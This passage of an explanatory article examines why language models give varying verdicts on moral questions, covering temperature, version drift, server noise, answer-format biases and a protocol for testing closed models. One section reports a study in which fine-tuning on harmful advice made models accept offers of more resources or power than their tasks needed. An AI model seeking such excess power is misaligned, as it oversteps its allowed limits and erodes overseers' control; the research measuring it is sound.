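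Fine-tuning on human choices helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more decisions from each person. The accuracy of the best one, a Qwen model, rose from 58 to 77 percent when it had to choose a patient. When the models could also flip a coin, they learned to do so, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model that flips the coin about as often as people do is therefore only weak evidence that it does so in the same cases.

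### The same verdict for other reasons

Even a model that matches people's verdicts may give different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and select the principles behind some of their judgments. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict in 88 or 89 percent of cases.

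In one case, someone asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. This difference recurred across the cases about duties and excuses, where people's most common classification was "irrelevant", at 38 percent, and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

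Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' sets of principles by dividing the number both selected by the number either selected. If one cites harm and honesty and the other only harm, the overlap is 0.5. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between people, and 0.69 between the leading models. People and models thus differed only slightly more than people differed among themselves. The larger difference is that the models agreed with one another much more than people did.

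People who agree about a case for different reasons may disagree when the case changes. Someone who objects to a broken promise because of the harm it causes may excuse a harmless one, while someone who objects to the breach of trust may not. The people in the study shared a broadly Central European background, so a more diverse group might have given a wider range of reasons.

### Training a model to reproduce people's answers

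If maximising a reward narrows the spread of answers, a developer could instead train a model to match the share of people who give each answer. Jo tried this on a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. The training data gave the share of respondents who chose each option, rather than a single correct answer, and the loss was lowest when the model reproduced those shares.

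Jo measured the remaining mismatch by how much probability would have to move between options, and how far along the scale, to match the poll. (This is the Wasserstein distance. Moving from "a top priority" to "should not be done" counts for more than moving to the next option.)

| Method | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
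| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, questions used in training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, unseen questions | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned model did almost as well on unseen questions as on those it had trained on. Choosing the best temperature for each question did slightly better, but this requires knowing the poll results in advance. Temperature can spread out the probabilities, but it can't change which answer is most likely.

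Training on one topic improved the match on almost every other topic, and most on related ones, such as trust in institutions after training on politics. Open-ended questions were harder. Jo trained the model on a game-show dataset in which 100 people answered each question, for example by naming something to read besides books. On unseen questions, the average mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.07 to 0.67.

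The training had side effects that were hard to predict. After the poll questions, the model did worse on a general knowledge test in almost all the subjects shown. After the game-show questions, it did better on the same test, but it stopped about one in three stories too early and often told jokes without the punchline.

Jo also asked the poll-trained model for free-form answers on topics including the death penalty and universal healthcare, and noticed no difference from the original model. Training a model to match the public's proportions on multiple-choice questions may therefore do little to change the advice it writes in full. Jo read the answers informally and they came from one very small model, so they don't show how a large chatbot would respond to the same training on moral dilemmas.

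### Whether a model should mirror the split

For some purposes, a model's answers clearly should divide in the same proportions as people's opinions, such as when a researcher uses the model to try out a survey or a voter wants to know how a ballot measure is likely to fare. Jo gives both as reasons for the work.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that when a model gives moral advice, always returning one option hides reasonable disagreement and makes that option look more authoritative than it is. People then find it harder to challenge a recommendation about, for example, who should get an organ. Russo and colleagues add that people are most likely to ask for advice about unclear cases, where models' verdicts were furthest from the range of human views.

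One argument for giving a single considered answer is that people want consistent advice. Cheung told 404 Media that people would be wary of a friend whose advice was inconsistent. There is also no reason to think that the share of people who hold a moral view equals the chance that it is correct. If 40 percent of writers are mistaken about whether a practice is cruel, a model that gives answers in the same proportions will mislead 40 percent of the people who ask. A developer who wants a model to reflect opinion also has to decide whose opinion to use, since one model can't match two countries that disagree.

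How people weigh these arguments depends partly on whether they see moral disagreement as a sign of error. If they think careful reasoning would lead most people to the same verdict, they will want the model to reason carefully and report the result. But those who think reasonable people can weigh loyalty and honesty differently without anyone being wrong will find a single verdict misleading, however carefully the model reached it.

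Sampling different verdicts for different users serves neither view well, since each user usually sees only one. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes repeated questions, and they suggest "Overton-style" answers, which bring several moral perspectives together in one reply. Such an answer could still recommend a course of action. The model, or the company that trains it, would have to select which views to include, because few people would want a balanced discussion of whether to steal from a toddler. If the answer includes how many people hold each view, that number should come from a survey, because the model's own probabilities are not a reliable estimate after pre-training on uneven text and post-training on ratings.

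## How far the sources of variation can be separated

Training and later updates set the probability that a model gives each verdict, and sampling then picks a verdict according to that probability. Human disagreement affects the answer through training, so it and sampling can both explain the same variation. Suppose divided human opinion leaves a model with a 0.6 probability of saying that breaking a certain promise is right. Two runs would then disagree 48 percent of the time. This disagreement would disappear if the company switched to greedy decoding, apart from any rounding effects, or if it trained the model until the probability was 1. Removing either cause alone removes the whole effect, so nobody can divide the 48 percent into a share due to sampling and a share due to human disagreement.

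Researchers can measure how much the disagreement between answers changes when they alter one factor and keep the rest the same. Any percentage they report depends on which comparison they chose.

### Two versions of a model

Suppose the old version of a model answers "yes" to a moral question with probability 0.9 and the new version with probability 0.6.

| Pair of answers | Calculation | Chance of disagreement |
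|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the old version | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Two runs of the new version | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Average within a version | (0.18 + 0.48) / 2 | 0.33 |
| One run of each version | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

Comparing answers across versions adds 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09 to the disagreement, which is (0.9 − 0.6)².

Statisticians usually split the variance instead. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This is 0.09 for the old version and 0.24 for the new one, so the average variance within a version is 0.165. The two probabilities each lie 0.15 from their mean of 0.75, so the variance between versions is 0.15² = 0.0225. The sum is 0.1875, which is the variance of a pool containing equal numbers of answers from both versions (0.75 × 0.25).

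The update therefore accounts for 12 percent of the variance in the pool (0.0225 / 0.1875), but for 21 percent of the disagreement between one answer from each version (0.09 / 0.42). The figures differ because two answers drawn at random from the pool often come from the same version. If the pool held nine old answers for every new one, the update would account for 7 percent of the variance.

The share of disagreement due to the update also depends on the temperature. If the answers are one word long, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the two versions' probabilities of "yes" to about 0.988 and 0.692. The update then accounts for 28 percent of the disagreement across versions, although neither version's weights have changed. With greedy decoding, both versions always answer "yes", so the update seems to have had no effect.

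*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns the brands that chatbots recommend, gives a more general split that applies to any score:

total variance = sampling + wording + model + version and time + interactions

In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of the update depends on the temperature here. According to the paper, version drift can look like noise. A tester who unknowingly collected half of the answers from each version would see 75 percent "yes" and calculate a reversal rate of 0.375, with no sign that two versions were involved.

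### The same request on the same day and the next

A tester who gets a different answer the next morning may wrongly suspect an overnight update. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a Qwen model rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem at temperature zero. When they sent 100 identical requests again at least 24 hours later, only 78 of the rankings were exactly the same. They first made the same mistake, calling the change "overnight drift", and then corrected it.

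To check whether the overnight drift was more than run-to-run noise, they sent the same 100 requests in five sessions on each of two days, with at least two hours between sessions on the same day. The median share of rankings that matched exactly was 80.5 percent for pairs of sessions on the same day and 80.0 percent for pairs on different days. They then split the ten sessions into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways, treating each group as a day, and 98 percent of these groupings gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The overnight drift was therefore ordinary run-to-run noise.

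A second round, on five days in August 2026, gave almost the same result, with 81.5 percent agreement within a day and 81.0 percent across days. But same-day agreement was 78.0 percent on one day and 82.5 percent on two others, and Zhu and Zhang recorded nothing beforehand that would have identified the day with lower agreement.

They also sent the requests to models from four companies.

| Company | Same-day agreement | Cross-day agreement | Fingerprint returned |
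|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | 87.9% | One constant value |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 77.5% | 78.0% | None |
| Mistral | 74.0% | 74.0% | None |

The fingerprints, which are meant to identify the system behind an answer, did not predict whether two answers would match. OpenAI's rankings agreed 85.4 percent of the time when the fingerprints were the same and 88.4 percent when they differed. A saved fingerprint would therefore have been weaker evidence about GPT-4o's answers in March 2026. If that model's fingerprints changed as often, two different values nine days apart would have meant little.

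In a separate test, Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels, which are supposed to prevent other requests from affecting an answer. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.28 percent of the rankings differed between runs. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.75 percent differed, about as many as on the steadiest commercial service. Both figures leave out badly formed replies and are higher when those are counted. Batch-invariant kernels made the system Thinking Machines Lab tested fully repeatable, but evidently not this one. A busy server can therefore produce this much variation, but the experiment does not show that load caused the variation on the commercial services.

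Ranking solutions to arithmetic problems is very different from answering an ethical question, and an exact match between two rankings of ten items is a strict standard. In the original replay, the model put the same solution first 95 percent of the time, and pairs of solutions kept their order 98.6 percent of the time. A single moral verdict is more like the choice of a top solution than a full ranking, so the replay does not show that a fifth of moral verdicts change from one run to the next.

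The method can also miss real changes, because the extra disagreement is the square of the shift in probability. If the probability of "yes" moved by 10 points on every question overnight, cross-day disagreement would rise by only 1 point. Even the large fall in GPT-4o's "yes" answers in March added only about 2.5 points, which is below the 3-point threshold Zhu and Zhang had set in advance for a meaningful difference. Comparing the share of "yes" answers on each date is therefore a better way to detect a change in a yes-or-no verdict, provided there are enough runs on each date.

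### A moral position or a habit of answering

Even if nothing changes between runs, a 70–30 split between "yes" and "no" may have little to do with morality. Huang tested yes-or-no answers to find out what makes up such a split, and also tracked models over several weeks.

Suppose a tester asks a model whether it approves of breaking a promise, and it answers "yes" in 70 percent of runs. The tester then asks whether it opposes breaking the promise. A "no" to this second question counts as support for breaking it, as does a "yes" to the first.

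| "Yes, I approve" | "Yes, I oppose" | Average support for breaking the promise | Pull towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 0.4 |

All three models have a reversal rate of 42 percent on the original question. But the model in the top row leans towards breaking the promise, while the one in the bottom row favors neither keeping nor breaking it and tends to answer "yes".

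If p₊ is the probability of supporting the act when support requires a "yes", and p₋ is the probability when support requires a "no", then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
pull = p₊ − p₋

The pull cancels out of the stance, and the stance cancels out of the pull.

A pull towards "yes" could still be a pull towards the option listed first, so Huang asked each question with "yes" first and again with "no" first. Averaging the two pulls gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull with "yes" first was −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position, which implies a pull of about −0.49 with "no" first. The model tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed, and it favoured the option listed last. Some of its answers were unusable, so the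 exact figures are less certain than for most of the other models.

Even this can't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, because the two always go together in a yes-or-no question. In a further test, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant the affirmative verdict, which label came first, and whether the question asked about approval or opposition. Huang calls a remaining tendency to affirm more often than deny *verdict attachment*. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall pull of only −0.08 on ordinary yes-or-no questions, so it would have passed the simpler check, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest of any model tested. It tended to affirm both that it approved of an act and that it opposed the same act.

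These habits matter most when a model has no strong view. Huang models the probability of supporting an act as

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

where θ is the model's position according to its separate numerical ratings, m is the strength of the pull, and s describes how gradually the verdict changes as the position changes. Take s = 0.3. A model with no position (θ = 0) and a pull of 0.25 says "yes, I approve" 70 percent of the time, and so does a model with a position of 0.25 and no pull. If the position is a strong 0.9, the same pull of 0.25 only moves support between about 90 and 98 percent.

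The value of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the models and settings, although all ran at a temperature of 1. A model with a slight preference of 0.1 and no pull would choose the preferred verdict 97 percent of the time at the lowest value of s and 53 percent at the highest. A nearly even split may therefore come from how a model turns a preference into a verdict, and two models with the same preference can differ greatly in how often they give the opposite verdict.

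Huang found a fairly simple remedy in letting the model state its decision in its own words and having another model classify it. Both classifier models identified a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 such answers. The decisions matched the numerical ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. Reasoning also helped in some cases, moving Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero, but other models kept some of their tendencies or developed different ones.

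All of this evidence comes from 20 well-known dilemmas, but the form of a question also affects how models judge everyday disputes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that a model judging the same dispute in three task formats gave the same verdict in all three only 35.7 percent of the time. In one format, the model gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of that advice agreed on only 66.1 percent of it, so some of the apparent changes in verdict may come from the sorting.

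Huang's method can remove the effects of the question's form from a split in answers, but it can't show whether the remaining position came from human writing, raters' preferences or examples written by another model.

### What a human-like spread of answers shows

Anyone who controls the temperature can change how much a model's answers vary without changing anything the model has learned. If the answers to a question vary about as much as people disagree about it, that match does not by itself show that the model has picked up the human disagreement.

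The preprint *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026) compares 300 managers and executives with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on workplace dilemmas, such as whether to lay off staff. Each model answered 240 scenarios ten times at each of four temperatures.

| Source of answers | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| Models at 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Models at 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Models at 0.7 | 0.41 |
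| Models at 1.0 | 0.49 |
| People | 0.42 |

The temperature of 0.7 was chosen after the results showed that the models were about as consistent as people at that setting, according to the preprint, where the similarity is described as "a calibration result, not a finding". At 0.3 the same models would have seemed more consistent than people, and at 1.0 less consistent.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its dates are inconsistent. It reports using a January 2025 snapshot of GPT-4 in September 2024. The exact figures therefore deserve caution, but the objection to the inference doesn't depend on them.

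Fitting the temperature is legitimate when the aim is to imitate people. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) fitted each model's temperature to bring its answers to test questions as close as possible to those of human test-takers. Larger models needed higher temperatures because they put almost all their probability on one option. The fitted temperature measures how much a model's probabilities must be spread out to resemble people's answers, so the resemblance is not evidence that the model learned how divided people were.

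Adjusting the temperature can't always make a model's answers vary as much as people's do. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words like "only" and "even", the model's answers hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9999 at a temperature of 1 still gives it 0.99 at a temperature of 2.

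Consistent answers from a model also do not show that people agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) sampled 25 models at a temperature of 1 on questions about what someone should do in a social situation. On questions that divided people, all 25 models gave more uniform answers than people did.

People and models also vary for different reasons. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), a study in which models identified emotions in texts, attributes human disagreement to differences in perception, culture and interpretation of context. Temperature changes only how concentrated a model's answers are.

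### The case for a temperature of 1

There is arguably a principled reason to use a temperature of 1. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training text, so a model without fine-tuning, sampled at that setting, should reproduce the split in what people wrote in similar contexts, without anyone adjusting the temperature to get that result.

This is a good argument for untuned models, but it links their probabilities to text, which is not a survey of opinion and doesn't show whether the writers were firmly opposed or undecided. The model also has to generalise to questions nobody has asked in quite the same way, and its probabilities may be wrong there even if they were accurate on the training text.

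The argument is much weaker for the chatbots that people use. With the reward and penalty from the earlier post-training example, training multiplies the odds of the favoured verdict by about 148. A chatbot that answers "right" 60 percent of the time could therefore have started from a base model that gave that answer only 1 percent of the time. Sampling the chatbot at a temperature of 1 reproduces its tuned probabilities, but those may differ greatly from the proportions in human writing.

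A better test would check, across many questions and at a temperature chosen in advance, whether the model's answers vary most on the questions that divide people. For one-word answers, changing the temperature moves every probability towards or away from one half but never changes which questions are closest to it. A tester therefore could not create such a match by adjusting one temperature for all the questions.

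The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Scherrer and colleagues found that most models were less certain about ambiguous moral cases than about clear ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the probabilities models gave each option with the shares of people who chose it. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models it tested were overconfident even where their preferences differed from people's. Some other models were undecided, which the paper attributes to "probabilistic uncertainty rather than genuine ambiguity". Even a close match between models and people would not establish the cause, since a vaguely worded question might make both hesitate without either influencing the other.

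### Changing the training data

The direct way to test whether disagreement in the data causes disagreement in the answers is to train copies of a model on different data and keep everything else the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this design, but to test whether bad advice in the training data makes a model more self-interested.

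Kaplan fine-tuned copies of two small open models on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then tested whether the copies would turn down offers of more resources or power than their task needed. The table shows the change in how often copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning model, turned down such offers, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

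| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | −15.0 points | −0.9 points |
| 75% | −30.4 points | −1.2 points |
| 100% | −42.9 points | −12.1 points |

With reasoning off, the effect grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. Kaplan repeated some of the training with a different random seed and got similar results, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the pattern. With reasoning on, the same weights showed no change distinguishable from zero at shares of up to 75 percent. The size of the training effect therefore depends on whether the model reasons before answering, and this interaction makes a single percentage for "the effect of training" misleading.

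A study of moral disagreement could follow the same plan. Researchers would train copies of a base model on passages about a set of moral questions, with 90, 70 or 50 percent of the passages on one side, and then test them on related questions that were not in the training data. If the probability of each verdict followed these proportions, that would be strong evidence that disagreement in the training text causes variation in the answers. Jo's fine-tuning on opinion polls came close to this for multiple-choice questions, but it used actual poll results instead of deliberately varying the proportions. Fine-tuning an already trained model also only approximates the effect of changing the much larger pre-training data.

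### What outsiders can and cannot test

The comparisons differ in what they hold fixed, and several require access that only the company has.

| What the tester changes | What stays fixed | What the result can show | Possible for outsiders with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs in one session) | Model name, input, settings | The reversal rate from sampling and server noise combined | Yes |
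| The date | Model name, input, settings | Whether the service's answers changed, but not why | Yes |
| The version | Input, settings, dates | The combined effect of everything that differs between the versions | Yes, while both are available |
| The form of the question | Model, dilemma, settings | How much of a split comes from the form | Yes |
| The temperature | Weights, input | How the spread depends on the sampling setting | Only if the API accepts the setting |
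| The load on the server | Weights, input, greedy decoding | The effect of batching and rounding | No |
| The post-training | Base model, test questions | Whether post-training widened or narrowed a split | No |
| The training data | Model design, training method, test questions | Whether disagreement in the data causes disagreement in the answers | No |

Outsiders can measure how much a closed model's answers vary, and how much the variation depends on the date, version and wording. They can't trace a split in the answers to human disagreement, because that requires access to the base model or the training data. Experiments on open models can show that a mechanism works, but applying the result to GPT-6 Astra or Claude means inferring from similar systems.

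Better detection methods don't remove this limit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning from the token probabilities that an API returns, but only 23 percent of the working services it tried on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. *You've Changed* (2025) needs only the text of the answers, and compares linguistic features of samples collected at different times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the weights have changed between two times, and tries to make as few requests as possible. A positive result from any of these methods could mean that the company changed the model's tone, its safety training or its answers about promises.

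*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for whether a service is running the model it claims to run. The test requires a complete copy of that model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

Zhu and Zhang propose that researchers state in every study how well they could identify the model they tested. At the lowest level, the researcher knows only a model name, and the results describe that service during the test period. At the middle level, the company promises that a snapshot's weights are fixed, although its behaviour may still vary. At the highest level, the researcher runs a recorded copy of the weights on known hardware and software and checks that the answers are repeatable. Studies of closed models can't reach the highest level.

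### A minimal protocol

A tester who wants to compare two versions of a closed model, and also notice changes over time, could do the following for each moral question:

1. **Write five prompts.** Four ask for a yes or no, covering approval and opposition with each answer listed first. The fifth asks for a decision in free text.
2. **Run ten sessions.** Hold five within one week and five about a month later, at different times of day.
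3. **Test both versions in every session.** Send each prompt five times to each version, in random order and in a fresh conversation each time.
4. **Log every request.** Save the complete input, the settings, the time, the model name requested, the model name returned, any fingerprint, the number of reasoning tokens and the full answer.
5. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Decide how to count refusals and undecided answers, and how large a difference would matter, before collecting the data.

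This takes 250 runs per version, or 500 per question, so twenty questions would need 10,000 runs. That can be inexpensive if the answers are short. Zhu and Zhang paid about 21 yuan (roughly 3 dollars) for the 4,000 requests in their test of four companies. Long answers from the most expensive models would cost far more.

For a single question, 200 yes-or-no runs per version give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points between versions when the answers are nearly balanced. The 100 runs from each week can detect a change of about 20 percentage points over the month. These figures assume independent runs, so the detectable differences are somewhat larger if answers within a session resemble one another. Kaplan's results suggest adding questions before improving the scoring, because the scoring model caused only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in comparisons,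 and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness.

Testing both versions in every session matters more than the exact number of runs. If someone tests the old version in June and the new one in July, a busier server or a change in the testing software could look like an effect of the update. When both versions run side by side, such problems should usually affect both. If only one version's answers change over the month, the cause is more likely to be specific to that version. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so very small differences need particular caution.

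The tester should also run a small pilot and confirm that each setting works. Zhu and Zhang found four cases where a service did not handle a setting or field as documented. In their first attempt at the same-day test, the instruction to turn off reasoning never reached the model, and all 100 responses were unusable. In their original study, they had required 99 percent agreement without first measuring how much agreement was possible. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand requests would have revealed the problem before they made nearly 53,000.

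Suppose the yes-or-no answers to a set of questions give these results:

| Pair of answers | Disagreement | Excess over repeated runs | Typical shift in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version, prompt and session | 30% | – | – |
| Different prompt | 38% | 8 points | 28 points |
| Different month | 31% | 1 point | 10 points |
| Different version | 45% | 15 points | 39 points |

Each of the last three rows changes only the factor named. The typical shift is the square root of the excess, so a 15-point excess means the probabilities of "yes" differed by about 39 points between the versions. The one-point excess between months could easily be chance, and the tester would need to shuffle the sessions to find out. The excesses are not shares of a whole. The 30 percent baseline is how often sampling and server noise produce different verdicts from the probabilities these two versions already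 have, whatever in their training produced those probabilities, so it does not separate the effect of sampling from that of human disagreement.
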